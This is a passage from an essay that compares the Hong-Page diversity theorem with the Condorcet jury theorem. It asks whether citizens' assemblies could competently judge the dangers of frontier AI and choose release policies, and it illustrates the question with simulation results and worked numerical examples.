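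He suggested that a real expert might instead be able to scan all the dimensions at once and pick a promising place to start, see beyond the neighbouring cars, or resist settling too early for an answer that is only locally best. He suspected that a diverse group would then fare like the 50,000 challengers who played chess against Garry Kasparov on the internet, who did well but lost. He added that one should count the effort of mobilising 50,000 fairly skilled players to do almost as well as one grandmaster.

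In the extreme case, Thompson notes, the ablest problem solver on the ring checks every point, and no combination of others can beat it. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that nobody always finds the best answer. That is fair for a hard problem, but it leaves open how close an expert may come to doing so. Each of Tetlock's abilities would remove some of the expert's stopping points, and an expert with few enough of them might have little to gain from a varied group.

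Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and four colleagues tested what happens when high scores reflect more than luck. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), they first repeated the original simulation with groups of nine. The random groups averaged 94.82 and the groups of best performers 92.53, and the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 rings. But the best performers had quite different heuristics from one ring to the next. The jumps 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best heuristics on one ring, but in none of the best nine on either of the next two rings.

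A longer preprint of the same work, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, reports a correlation of only 0.16 between a problem solver's scores on two different rings when the values are fully random. Grim and colleagues conclude that the winners are better described as the luckiest than as experts, because an expert should also do well on new questions in her field.

They then made the landscape smoother by giving random values only to points some distance apart and joining those points with straight lines. The smoothing factor is the average distance between them. At a factor of 1, the correlation between rings rises to 0.89, and at 4 it reaches 0.98, so skill on one ring carries over almost completely to another. At a factor of 6, nearly all the best performers can look 1 step ahead, which lets them climb any slope, and 12 steps ahead, which gives them the best chance of crossing a valley.

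Random groups still beat groups of the best performers up to a smoothing factor of about 4, above which the best performers win. At a factor of 6, the group of best performers averages 0.760 and the random group 0.756. Skill already carries over from one ring to the next at factors of 1 to 3, so expertise appears before the groups of best performers start to win.

At a factor of 6, the gap between the two groups is tiny compared with how much both lose. Random groups fall from about 95 out of 100 on the rugged ring to about 76 on the smoother one, and the best performers fall nearly as far. Grim and colleagues explain that a smoother ring also has wider valleys, which are hard to cross with jumps of at most 12 steps. When a valley is wider than that, everyone in the population gets stuck on the same minor peak, so choosing different members cannot help much.

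Longer jumps do help. At a smoothing factor of 8, groups of the best performers do better when jumps go up to 12, but random groups do better again once jumps can go up to 24. Grim and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, random groups do better if the longest possible jump is at least three times the smoothing factor. They also tried groups of three, six and nine, and smaller groups gained more from choosing the best performers.

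### A task with something to learn

Reijula and Kuorikoski changed the task in another way. They kept the random ring but laid a "stairway" over it, a series of rising values that a group can climb only with the right jumps, for example 5 steps and then 12. Ability can then make a difference, because only some heuristics suit the stairway. They measure the task's complexity by the number of different jumps the stairway requires.

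On stairways with three jumps, over 100 different landscapes, groups of the best performers generally beat random groups. Their lead shrank as the groups grew, and beyond ten members there was no significant difference. As a group of best performers grows, its members duplicate more of one another's jumps, while a random group comes closer to covering the full set of jumps. The best performers led clearly when both the group and the number of jumps were small, and random groups had a slight advantage when both were large.

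This agrees with Grim and colleagues on group size, and with the panel formula. A small group needs the right skills, and is more likely to have them if somebody selects for them. A large random group will probably have them anyway if the population does.

Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an older model by Hong and Page, which treats a problem as a string of yes-or-no decisions and a heuristic as a fixed set of decisions to reverse. With 20 decisions, random groups and groups of best performers did about equally well once the starting point and the order of moves varied. This is weak evidence against diversity, because diversity can hardly help in this model. Applying the same reversal twice cancels it, so from any given starting point, somebody with four heuristics can reach only 16 of about a million arrangements.

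In that model's four-solver example, Solver 2 adds 0.13 to what Solver 1 achieves alone, Solver 3 adds nothing, and Solver 4 adds 0.27. Reijula and Kuorikoski measured how often a new member adds more than the one before. The chance was 23% in groups of three and fell to 12% in groups of eight. So the pattern isn't a fluke, but they warn that investing in individual ability may still be the better choice on average.

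### Is it diversity or randomness that helps?

Thompson also disputed Hong and Page's explanation of why random groups win. She built groups of ten that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that random groups succeed because of their randomness, which also helps many computer algorithms, and that diversity contributes nothing.

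The economist Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that Thompson's criticisms of the theorem were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, though he thought her point about randomness was valuable for theorists of democracy. Grim and colleagues found evidence against that point when they built groups whose members duplicated one another's jumps as little as possible. These groups beat random groups at every smoothing factor. Thompson's groups could be very diverse on Hong and Page's rough measure, which counts the same jumps in a new order as different, and still share many stopping points.

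Thompson has a stronger argument than Kuehn about ability. According to Kuehn, the theorem shows that a group of low-ability, diverse people can outperform a more uniform group of high-ability people. Thompson objects that the random group in the proof is large enough to contain a copy of everyone, including the best individual. The theorem therefore compares the best person plus many others with the best person alone, and it gives no reason to leave the best person out.

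Grim and colleagues' preprint supports including her. It reports results for groups of nine that mix best performers with random members. When members took turns, as in the original simulation, and the smoothing factor was above 8, a group with one best performer and eight random members beat the groups built for maximum coverage. Adding more best performers helped until there were seven or eight. In a "tournament", where everybody searches at once from the same point and the group adopts the highest answer anyone finds, every mixed group beat both the all-random group and the group of only best performers. Groups with three or four best performers did best.

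## How does the condition differ from being right more than half the time?

The Hong-Page theorem does not apply to a yes-or-no vote, so someone who wants citizens to vote on whether an AI system is too dangerous to release needs another result, usually the Condorcet jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. Landemore, Anderson and others discuss the two theorems side by side, but the theorems require different things of a citizen, and a person can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

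### Condorcet's theorem

In the theorem, n voters choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct, and the majority wins. (An odd n rules out ties.) There are two premises. Independence means that learning whether one voter is right tells you nothing about whether another is. Competence means that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is above one half. The probability that the majority is right is

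`P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)`, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With many votes, the share that are correct settles near p, the probability that each vote is correct. The majority is therefore almost certainly right when p is above one half and almost certainly wrong when p is below it.

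| Chance that each voter is right | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 49% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time if each voter is right 55% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time. The political theorist Robert Goodin and the philosopher David Estlund call this reversal "the sting in Condorcet's tail". They also point out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40, and no one can tell which from the count alone. Floors have no such tipping point, because raising everyone's worst stopping point a little raises the worst that a group can do by at least as much, whatever the starting level.

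### What weaker members do to a group

Real voters differ in ability, and the theorem can allow for that. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) reported in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that only the average competence of a large group needs to be above one half. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if the average stays above one half, and 0 if it stays below. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) proved this in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*.

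In a small group, the members' average accuracy can be above one half while their majority is right less than half the time, or the reverse. Three voters who are right 72%, 72% and 0% of the time average 48%, but their majority is right 52% of the time, because it is right whenever the two good voters are both right. Three voters at 100%, 28% and 28% average 52%, but their majority is right only 48% of the time. Grofman and colleagues show that such reversals can happen only when the average is between about 47.1% and 52.9%. If the average is exactly one half, the majority of even a huge group may be right anywhere from 39% to 61% of the time, depending on how ability is spread among its members.

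According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average version keeps the conclusion about the limit but loses the guarantee that a larger group does better than a smaller one. A new member may be much worse than the existing ones, and her vote counts as much as theirs.

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. Adding two people who toss coins lowers that to 61%. Adding two people who are right 40% of the time lowers it to 54%, and adding 98 such people lowers it to about 3%. *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, by Feld and Grofman, shows that newcomers who are right more than half the time can help even if they are weaker than the existing members. When someone who is right 70% of the time votes with two people who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 69.6% of the time, slightly less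 often than she is alone. With four such people, the majority is right 71.7% of the time.

A weak member of a Hong-Page group does no comparable damage as long as she never moves to a worse answer, because she cannot add a place where the group gets stuck. In a particular search, she may still lead the group to a worse final answer by taking an early turn. An idle member cannot do even that, whereas the coin-tosser, her nearest equivalent among voters, dilutes everyone else's votes.

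A voter who is right less than half the time can still provide information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, if votes are independent, the best way to combine them on a yes-or-no question gives each voter a weight that rises with their chance of being right and is negative when that chance is below one half. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time is therefore as useful as someone who is right 90% of the time if the group knows this and reverses her vote, but groups rarely know it.

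Representation also affects the two models differently. Grim, Bramson and colleagues, in *Representation in Models of Epistemic Democracy*, take nine voters who are each right 60% of the time. A direct majority vote is right with probability 0.733. If the nine instead form three groups of three, and each group sends a representative who votes as its majority did, the probability falls to 0.716. The loss comes from cases where two groups are wrong by two votes to one and the third is unanimously right, so five of the nine voters are right but two of the three representatives are wrong. In their simulations of the search model, representation does almost no harm, and in one version it helps slightly.

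None of this establishes whether real voters are above one half. Romaniega Sancho (2022), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, finds that the theorem's conclusion holds either almost surely or almost never, depending on the probability measure, and that it almost surely fails on measures meant to capture what we should expect in advance. On that view, confidence in a majority has to come from evidence about the voters and the question, which the theorem does not provide.

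### How to divide the options

Many political questions have more than two possible answers. In *Epistemic Democracy* (2001), List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Each voter needs only to be more likely to vote for the correct option than for any particular wrong one. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the correct option wins then approaches 1.

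Voters can each be wrong most of the time and still usually choose correctly as a group. In one of List and Goodin's cases there are five options, and each voter picks the correct one with probability 0.35, the most tempting wrong one with probability 0.2, and each of the other three with probability 0.15. A plurality of 101 such voters is right about 97% of the time. But the group's accuracy depends heavily on how much more likely each voter is to pick the correct option than the most tempting wrong one. With three options and probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct option wins outright in only 36% of votes by 101 people, and in 49% of votes by 1,001.

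Grofman and colleagues had thought the restriction to two options less serious than it looks, because legislatures often settle a choice among many options by a series of votes on two at a time. List and Goodin doubt that one can split a choice in this way without changing it. Estlund's doubts about competence go further. He holds that whether a voter counts as competent can depend on how somebody has divided up the options, which he calls the disjunction problem. (A disjunction is a statement of the form "this or that", and it can put several options under one heading.)

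Suppose 101 voters are judging an AI system that is in fact safe to release as it stands. Each voter has a 40% chance of judging it safe, a 35% chance of judging that it needs extra safeguards, and a 25% chance of judging it too dangerous to release at all. In a vote among these three options, "safe" wins outright about 69% of the time. If the same voters, with the same opinions, are asked only whether the system is safe as it stands, those who want safeguards vote no along with those who would block it. Each voter is then right only 40% of the time, and the majority is right about 2% of the time. If the question is instead whether the system is too dangerous to release at all, each voter is right 75% of the time and the majority is almost always right.

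A related difficulty arises when the truth is very specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a panel deciding whether global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. If it will, the evidence probably fits several nearby figures just as well, so most panellists are likely to say no and be wrong. In any other case, they can easily give the right answer by saying no. A forecast that a particular AI system will cause a catastrophe by a particular route is also specific, and its denial covers every other outcome.

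Regrouping the options matters less in the search model, because it doesn't change the value of any candidate answer or how good a problem solver's stopping points are. Only the floor set by picking at random depends on the whole list of options.

### Shared errors and shared traps

The independence premise causes at least as much trouble as the competence premise. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". Voters can violate it even if they never talk to one another and vote by secret ballot. If a hundred citizens read the same misleading report about an AI system, their errors tend to occur together, even though each makes up her own mind.

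The standard repair is to require independence only once the shared influences are fixed. Among people who have read the same report, one person's mistake need not make another's more likely. But the competence premise then has to hold for every possible set of shared influences, including misleading ones, and most people who have read a misleading report will probably be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the two premises, since fixing more of the shared facts makes independence more plausible but competence less so.

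Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore weaken the competence premise. They allow voters to do worse than chance under some sets of facts, as long as voters do better than chance by any given margin at least as often as they do worse by that margin. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. If no set of facts gives voters exactly a 50% chance of being right, that limit is the probability that the shared evidence favors the right answer.

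Suppose the evidence is helpful 70% of the time and misleading 30% of the time. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 when the evidence is helpful and 0.4 when it is misleading, so a single voter is right 54% of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters is right about 69% of the time, and adding more voters can never raise this above 70%.

Shared errors affect voting much as shared traps affect the search model, but far fewer people need to be affected for the group to fail. A misleading report decides a vote once it convinces more than half the voters, whereas a trap stops a searching group only if every member falls into it. By the panel formula, a panel of 100 will almost certainly include someone who can leave a trap that 95% of people share, but a majority vote will almost certainly be wrong if 95% of people are wrong.

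This advantage depends on the group's ability to recognise a better answer. If five people each have an independent 60% chance of finding the correct answer, and they vote between it and a single wrong one, the majority is right 68% of the time. If everyone can immediately see which answer is better, only one person needs to find it, and the group succeeds 99% of the time. Condorcet's voters cannot compare answers in this way, so the group can rely only on the vote count.

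Most citizens' assemblies discuss a question before voting on it, so the two requirements apply at different stages. It may be enough for one member to find the better answer during the discussion, but more than half must recognise it at the vote. Discussion can help them do so, because people who share their sources each have more to base their judgment on. It also makes their votes more alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually improves judgment, though it can also spread misleading evidence or set off a cascade in which people copy one another.

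### Two judges

Condorcet's theorem treats an answer as either right or wrong, so narrowly missing the best answer is as bad as missing it by a long way. Landemore's version of the capability condition concerns how good a person's worst result is, whether or not she ever finds the best answer. Neither requirement implies the other, as an example with two judges shows. Both judges face the same ten candidate answers that the idler and the plodder faced, worth 0.1 to 1.

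The near-misser moves from any answer below 0.9 to the one worth 0.9, and stays at the best answer if she starts there. Her stopping points are worth 0.9 and 1, so she clears a share floor of 90%. She also clears the random-pick floor, since the average answer is worth 0.55, and the status-quo floor as long as the present arrangement is worth less than 0.9. She never makes an answer worse. But she ends at the best answer only when she starts there, which happens one time in ten. If 101 people like her each search alone and then vote, the second-best answer almost always wins. She fails the condition in List and Goodin's version of the theorem by a wide margin, because it requires each voter to favour the best answer over every other.

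The gambler names the best answer 60% of the time and the worst one otherwise. She meets Condorcet's requirement of being right more than half the time, and a majority of 101 independent gamblers is right 98% of the time. But 40% of her answers are worth 0.1, so she fails the random-pick floor and any share floor above 10%. She also breaks the never-worse rule whenever she starts from a better answer and ends at the worst one.

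A judge who is usually right can fail as a problem solver even if she is not careless like the gambler. The trapped expert is right nine times out of ten, never makes an answer worse, and gets stuck only at the worst answer, yet she fails every floor that the gambler fails.

A single near-misser averages 0.91 and a single gambler 0.64, so anyone choosing one adviser should prefer the near-misser. A group of 101 independent gamblers who vote averages 0.98, while 101 near-missers who share a habit still average 0.91. But if the gamblers' errors all have the same cause, they are right or wrong together and still average 0.64. Which requirement matters more therefore depends on whether the group votes, how large it is and whether its members make the same mistakes.

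A floor on a person's worst result stops being useful when there are only two possible answers. A floor above the value of the wrong answer requires her never to be wrong, and a floor at or below it requires nothing. A success rate still distinguishes between people in such cases, which is one reason jury theorems suit verdicts and the search model suits drafting policy.

### When one of the errors is a catastrophe

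Some of the most important questions about frontier AI have two possible answers, such as whether a given system would cause a catastrophe if its developer released it. Even if a lay judge gets such questions right more than half the time, that single success rate can hide what we most want to know.

Somebody who calls every system dangerous is always right about dangerous systems and always wrong about safe ones. Her overall success rate is just the share of systems that are dangerous, so it doesn't measure her judgment. The same holds for somebody who calls every system safe, whose success rate is the share that are safe. Unless exactly half of all systems are dangerous, one of these two people is right more than half the time and counts as competent by that standard.

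This is why many versions of the jury theorem require competence in each state of the world, where the state is the fact that makes one answer correct. A juror must be more likely right than wrong if the defendant is guilty, and also if the defendant is innocent. A judge of AI systems must be more likely than not to raise the alarm if a system is dangerous, and more likely than not to raise no alarm if it is safe. The two people who always give the same answer fail this condition because each is always wrong in one of the states.

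Suppose that 2 out of 100 systems are dangerous. The table compares these two people with a discerning judge who recognises 90% of dangerous systems and 80% of safe ones. The last column counts a missed catastrophe as 100 units of harm and a false alarm as 1.

| Judge | Right when the system is dangerous | Right when it is safe | Right overall | Expected harm over 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
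| Always says safe | 0% | 100% | 98% | 200 |
| Always says dangerous | 100% | 0% | 2% | 98 |
| Discerning | 90% | 80% | 80% | about 40 |

The person who always says "safe" has the highest overall success rate of the three, well above the discerning judge's. But if 101 discerning judges made independent errors in each state, their majority would almost never call a dangerous system safe or a safe one dangerous, while 101 people who always say "safe" would miss both dangerous systems.

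Condorcet's theorem also treats a missed catastrophe and a false alarm as equal errors, because it measures only the probability of being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can replace right and wrong with a value for each answer in each state, which lets the two errors differ. On the figures above, always saying "dangerous" does less harm than always saying "safe" if a missed catastrophe is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The theorem cannot determine this ratio, and people disagree about it, partly because they disagree about what the world would lose by holding back a safe system.

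Majority rule also treats the two errors alike, and a different voting rule can do better. For example, 101 independent voters might each say "dangerous" 45% of the time when a system is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is safe. They fail Condorcet's requirement because each misses a real danger more than half the time, and a majority vote detects only 16% of dangerous systems. If 34 votes, about a third, are enough to block a release, the group stops about 99% of dangerous systems and wrongly blocks about one safe system in a thousand.

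Majority rule requires people to be right more than half the time, both when the danger is real and when it isn't. Their votes are informative as long as they say "dangerous" more often when the danger is real. But if 20% say it when there is no danger and 45% say it when there is, the threshold has to fall between those two figures, and nobody can measure the higher one for a catastrophe that has never happened.

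The lack of past cases also makes a success rate hard to define, since competence depends on the type of question. Jurors may be right about most defendants but wrong about most of those accused by a convincing liar. A citizen may be right about most new technologies, less often right about software, and wrong about the first system able to deceive its testers. It isn't obvious which of these classes a new frontier system belongs to, and the available evidence may not settle whether it is dangerous. If it doesn't, even an unlimited number of voters could be wrong.

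A person fails a floor if even one of her possible stopping points is disastrous, however rarely she ends there. This has an uncomfortable consequence for the three judges in the table if holding back a safe system is tolerable and releasing a dangerous one is not. The person who always says "dangerous" meets the floor, because her worst result is a false alarm, while the discerning judge fails it, because she misses one dangerous system in ten.

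## What would the condition ask of a citizen judging frontier AI?

A citizens' assembly like the one Landemore and Tang propose would face three tasks. It might have to decide whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe, or give a percentage chance that it will. It might have to find a response to the danger or improve someone else's draft. And because hardly any member could examine the system personally, the assembly would have to decide whose testimony to believe.

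Jury theorems apply to the yes-or-no verdict because it has one right answer and the assembly can count votes. Groups usually average percentages instead, but the reasoning is similar because independent errors in both directions tend to cancel, while an error that everyone shares stays in the average. An assembly can also turn a percentage into a vote by asking whether the chance is above the level at which it would act.

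The capability condition fits the search for a response, where there are many possible answers and one member can improve on another's.

Neither result directly applies to choosing whom to believe. Suppose a company's scientist testifies that a system cannot help anyone build a weapon, and an outside tester testifies that it can. The assembly could vote on which of them is right, but its members' errors would not be independent, because they have all heard the same two witnesses. Members would also need a different skill, that of weighing people's records and interests, and someone who knows nothing about AI may be good at it. The search model leaves out testimony, because nobody in it has to trust anyone else about how good an answer is.

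### A search among policies

For one new system, the candidate answers might be unrestricted release, release after outside testing, access for vetted users only, or a halt. An invented example shows what searching among them involves. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. Outside testing causes 1 unit of harm through delay and prevents half of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Testing combined with restricted access causes 10 units of harm and prevents 80% of them. A halt causes 50 units of harm through lost benefits and prevents them all. The table gives each policy's expected harm, which is the harm the policy itself causes plus 1,000 times the remaining chance of catastrophe.

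| Chance of catastrophe under unrestricted release | Unrestricted release | Outside testing | Testing and restricted access | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.5 | 10.2 | 50 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 12 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 51 | 30 | 50 |
| 30% | 300 | 151 | 70 | 50 |

The best policy differs in every row. Testing becomes better than unrestricted release once the chance passes 0.2%, restricted access becomes better than testing alone at 3%, and a halt becomes better than restricted access at 20%. So the assembly cannot rank the responses without some judgment of the danger, though a rough one may be enough.

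Suppose the chance is 10% and the discussion starts from unrestricted release. An accountant, used to outsiders checking a company's books, proposes outside testing, which cuts the expected harm from 100 to 51. She thinks only about who does the checking, so outside testing is her stopping point. A pharmacist, used to selling some drugs only on prescription, then proposes giving access only to vetted users. That cuts the expected harm to 30, and no policy in the table does better.

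To clear the random-pick floor here, a member must always end at a policy better than the average of the four. To clear the status-quo floor, she must always improve on unrestricted release, the present arrangement in this example. To clear a share floor of 60%, she must always get at least 60% of the way from the worst policy to the best.

A member who calls for a halt whatever the proposal clears all three floors if the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A halt then does 50 units of harm, compared with about 58 for the average policy and 100 for the status quo, and it lies 71% of the way from the worst policy to the best. If the chance is 1%, a halt is the worst of the four policies and she fails all three floors. A member who always chooses unrestricted release fails all three at 10% and only the status-quo floor at 1%. Neither member changes between the two cases, so whether a member counts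 as capable depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody in the assembly can observe.

Someone who always chooses outside testing clears every floor at 1% and 10%, and narrowly fails two at 30%. A middling policy can therefore be a fairly safe choice, though this result partly reflects the figures used.

Real proposals also differ in details that the table leaves out, such as who picks the testers, which result blocks a release and who can lift a halt. Ten such yes-or-no details make 1,024 versions of a single policy. Citizens may be most useful in judging these details. If the draft lets a company choose its own tester, a citizen who has seen a landlord choose his own surveyor can spot the flaw without having a view on how likely a catastrophe is.

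### Never making a proposal worse

The most demanding assumption in Hong and Page's model is the first, that nobody ever moves from a better answer to a worse one. The pharmacist's move from outside testing to restricted access cuts the expected harm from 51 to 30 if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but raises it from 6 to 12 if the chance is 1%. She has to know whether the chance is above or below 3% to be sure she isn't moving to a worse answer.

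Other moves are much less demanding. Outside testing beats unrestricted release at any chance of catastrophe above 0.2%, so members whose estimates range from 1% to 30% can agree on it. Having someone other than the company choose the tester helps at any level of danger if it has no drawbacks. A cautious member could follow the rule by making only moves like these. But she would then not move the assembly beyond outside testing even if the chance of catastrophe were 10%, when restricted access would be much better.

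It is also hard to check whether somebody has followed the rule. A problem solver on Hong and Page's ring can see the value of a point before she moves there, with no penalty for looking. People usually find out how good a policy is only after adopting it, and with a rare catastrophe they may not find out even then. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% under one policy and 2% under another, the chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is 82% under the safer policy and 67% under the riskier one. Somebody who initially thought either policy was equally likely to be in force should be only 55% confident that it is the safer one after twenty years without a catastrophe. If the catastrophe does happen, people may have no chance to apply what they learned.

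The philosopher Petr Špecián treats this kind of learning as central to the problem. His *Democracy and Anthropic Risk* covers dangers that human activity creates, from climate change to AI, and argues that democracies need to try new ways of making decisions. Trial and error works only if "failures must be survivable", so he suggests a "digital playground", modelled on online games, where groups could test rival democratic procedures and people could leave the ones that work badly. Such a playground might show that a certain kind of panel gets stuck less often on problems with known answers, but it could not show whether a halt is the right response to a system whose effects nobody has seen.

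A remedy can also create its own dangers, which Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call "response risk". One of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or another disaster stopped the spraying for long, the planet would warm very fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that constant worldwide surveillance might be needed to stop people from using civilisation-ending technologies, and Cremer and Kemp worry that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. The never-worse rule covers all the effects of a proposal, so a member who looks only at the danger from AI could break the rule while making AI safer.

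One could relax the rule by defining a policy's value as how good it looks on present evidence. A sensible precaution against a danger that turned out not to exist would then still count as an improvement, and nobody would have to predict the outcome. But members would need to agree on what the evidence supports, and the experts disagree about that.

### Does uncertainty favour citizens?

*Revisiting Plato's Cave* (2024), by Landemore and fellow political theorist Ryota Sakai, comes close to making it a general rule that citizens should decide when even experts cannot tell which proposals are better. It distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. In Plato's allegory, ordinary people watch shadows in a cave while philosophers climb out into the light. The paper replies that ordinary citizens should decide by default where uncertainty is greatest.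 Experts should gain power as a question becomes more predictable, with citizens and experts sharing power in between.

They base this on a systematic review, which was still a draft when they presented it at a conference in November 2024. Sakai used Scopus, a large index of academic publications, to collect everything that cited Hong and Page's 2004 paper or either edition of Page's book. After removing duplicates, he had 2,662 records. He kept the 642 whose titles or abstracts mentioned models or simulations, then the 52 that presented relevant simulation work on how groups search for answers, and added a few papers by hand. The main results come from the ten studies in the top tier, which rerun Hong and Page's simulation or analyse their mathematics.

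Every simulation study that covered very unpredictable problems, including the original, found that random groups beat groups of the best performers. Results were mixed on moderately predictable problems, and groups of the best performers usually won on highly predictable ones. One of the ten studies, by the economist John Weymark, confirms that the model is irrelevant to decisions between two options.

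For problems with some structure, the review recommends mixing experts and non-experts, relying on work by Holman, Berger and colleagues in *Diversity and Democracy*. Their team shares members with that of Grim and colleagues, and they report much the same best mixtures for groups of nine, with mostly experts if members work in turn and fewer experts if they all search at once. Landemore and Sakai think searching at once is closer to real discussion. They compare these groups with committees of the Brussels regional parliament, in which 45 citizens drawn by lot sit with 15 elected members.

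The 2,662 records may make the evidence seem more extensive than it is. Only five of the studies varied how predictable the problem was. Three of those used versions of the same computer model, and Reijula and Kuorikoski wrote the other two. The agreement among the five is some evidence, but much weaker than five independent confirmations.

A bigger problem is that "unpredictable" in these studies means only that the values follow no pattern. Everybody can still read the values on Hong and Page's ring exactly. People who are uncertain about AI catastrophe may know which policies are possible but have no way to tell which is better. One study in the review, by Hankins and colleagues, did add errors, and random groups still won on unpredictable problems, but the errors were in how members communicated.

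Suppose again that there are ten candidate answers, worth 0.1 to 1, and that nobody can tell a better answer from a worse one. Every group then ends at a random answer, so experts and citizens both average 0.55. The experts have no advantage, as Landemore and Sakai say, but the citizens do no better than a random pick and may end at the worst answer. Uncertainty can therefore remove the experts' advantage without improving the citizens' answers.

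Landemore and Sakai also move between two claims about the dark part of the cave, that nobody can identify the experts there and that none exist. If experts exist but nobody can identify them, a lottery is a reasonable way to make sure that some of them take part. If none exist, a lottery is no better than any other way of choosing. Their test for real expertise is whether a skill carries over from one problem to the next. Their example is asset managers, whom people pay 1% to 2% of their wealth a year although there is no evidence that their mathematical skill lets them beat an index fund over the long term. Forecasters of AI catastrophe fail this test because there are too few cases to judge them on, but somebody who tests safeguards can build up a record of finding holes that others later confirm, so experts are easier to identify on some parts of the AI question than on others.

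Their method for deciding which policy areas are dark is also doubtful. They use an index of how often American newspapers mention each area together with uncertainty, which they call a crude stand-in for predictability. Based on the scores, they assign health care (132) to citizens, regulation (110) to a mixed group, and national security (96) to experts. AI is not on the list, but frontier AI would go to a mixed group if officials treated it as regulation and to experts if they treated it as national security.

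### Are voters too ignorant or too biased?

In *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017), the philosopher Aaron Ancell argues against Landemore that Hong and Page's results do not show that democracy beats every undemocratic alternative, and that they suggest some alternatives would probably do better. Their theorem allows for this, because it does not cover groups chosen for both variety and competence. The members of a panel of security engineers, lawyers, economists and biologists, for example, might share fewer stopping points than a random sample of citizens would.

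Jason Brennan, a philosopher who has argued for limiting the vote to people with some political knowledge, makes a related point on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016). He agrees that democracy is better than oligarchy, but asks whether the rule of everyone beats "the rule of the many but not quite all". Somebody who accepts the theorem can still want a large and varied body of voters who all know something. In Hong and Page's terms, that would be a floor on ability, enforced by an exam. A floor helps the small panels in the earlier calculations, provided that the exam measures the right thing. It is not obvious what an exam on frontier AI should measure, since somebody could pass a test on how language models work and still be unable to tell a good safety policy from a bad one.

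Brennan also argues from the mistakes that people share. The economist Arnold Kling, who considers this Brennan's most devastating argument, quotes him as saying that systematically mistaken citizens have no cognitive diversity, because they all hold the same incorrect model of the world, so the Hong-Page theorem does not apply to them. But citizens can be systematically mistaken without all holding the same model. Their errors need only lean the same way on average, which is possible even if a third of them don't make the mistake. A vote would then fail, but a group searching for the answer together might still find it. Brennan's conclusion needs evidence that almost nobody can correct the mistake, and a survey showing that the average citizen is wrong does not provide it.

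The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters' errors should lean the same way. In his lead essay for a 2006 debate, introduced in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he disputed the common view that the public's errors cancel out. Cato Unbound's *Question for Estlund* (2006) summarises his reasoning that a wrong political belief does almost no harm to the person who holds it, because one vote hardly ever changes a result, so people can enjoy "emotionally appealing political beliefs at a bargain price". He also gave statistical evidence that voters' beliefs about economics are biased. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to My Critics* (2006), he noted that his three critics all agreed that voters have many false beliefs, and that none of them claimed the errors harmlessly cancel.

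Caplan's mechanism should be weaker on a small panel than in an election. If the other members of a panel of 101 vote as if tossing coins, one member decides the result about 8% of the time. In an election with a million voters, the figure is about 0.08%, and far lower if one side has a clear lead. A panel member therefore has a stronger reason to get the answer right, though she may still have reasons not to. Špecián points out that people sometimes take a position to show loyalty to their group, and panel members have to get along face to face. He adds that the wisdom of crowds fails if people are so irrational that they make predictable mistakes, or so rational that they say whatever benefits them.

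One reply is that experts can be at least as eager as ordinary citizens to adopt beliefs that suit their ideology. Henry Farrell, Hugo Mercier and Melissa Schwartzberg make this point in an essay excerpted in Crooked Timber's *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023), and they count Brennan, Caplan and themselves among those experts. They want to organise democratic disagreement to make good use of people's readiness to argue with one another. The warning about bias is fair for AI, where many of the people who know most about a system work for the company that sells it. But evidence that experts are biased, like the argument from uncertainty, does not show that citizens are capable.

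Landemore and Sakai reply to sceptics that complaints about the model's unrealistic simplicity may be a "category mistake", because a model can clarify a mechanism without describing any real parliament. They also say the theorem is supported by the results of a 2021 study by Aminpour and colleagues, which pooled the local knowledge of varied stakeholders. But nobody has the kind of local knowledge of an AI catastrophe that people have of a problem they live with. Landemore also argues that discussion weeds out bad arguments, so including ignorant or misguided people does little harm and may add a useful insight. This again relies on the never-worse rule, because it assumes that the group can recognise a bad argument.

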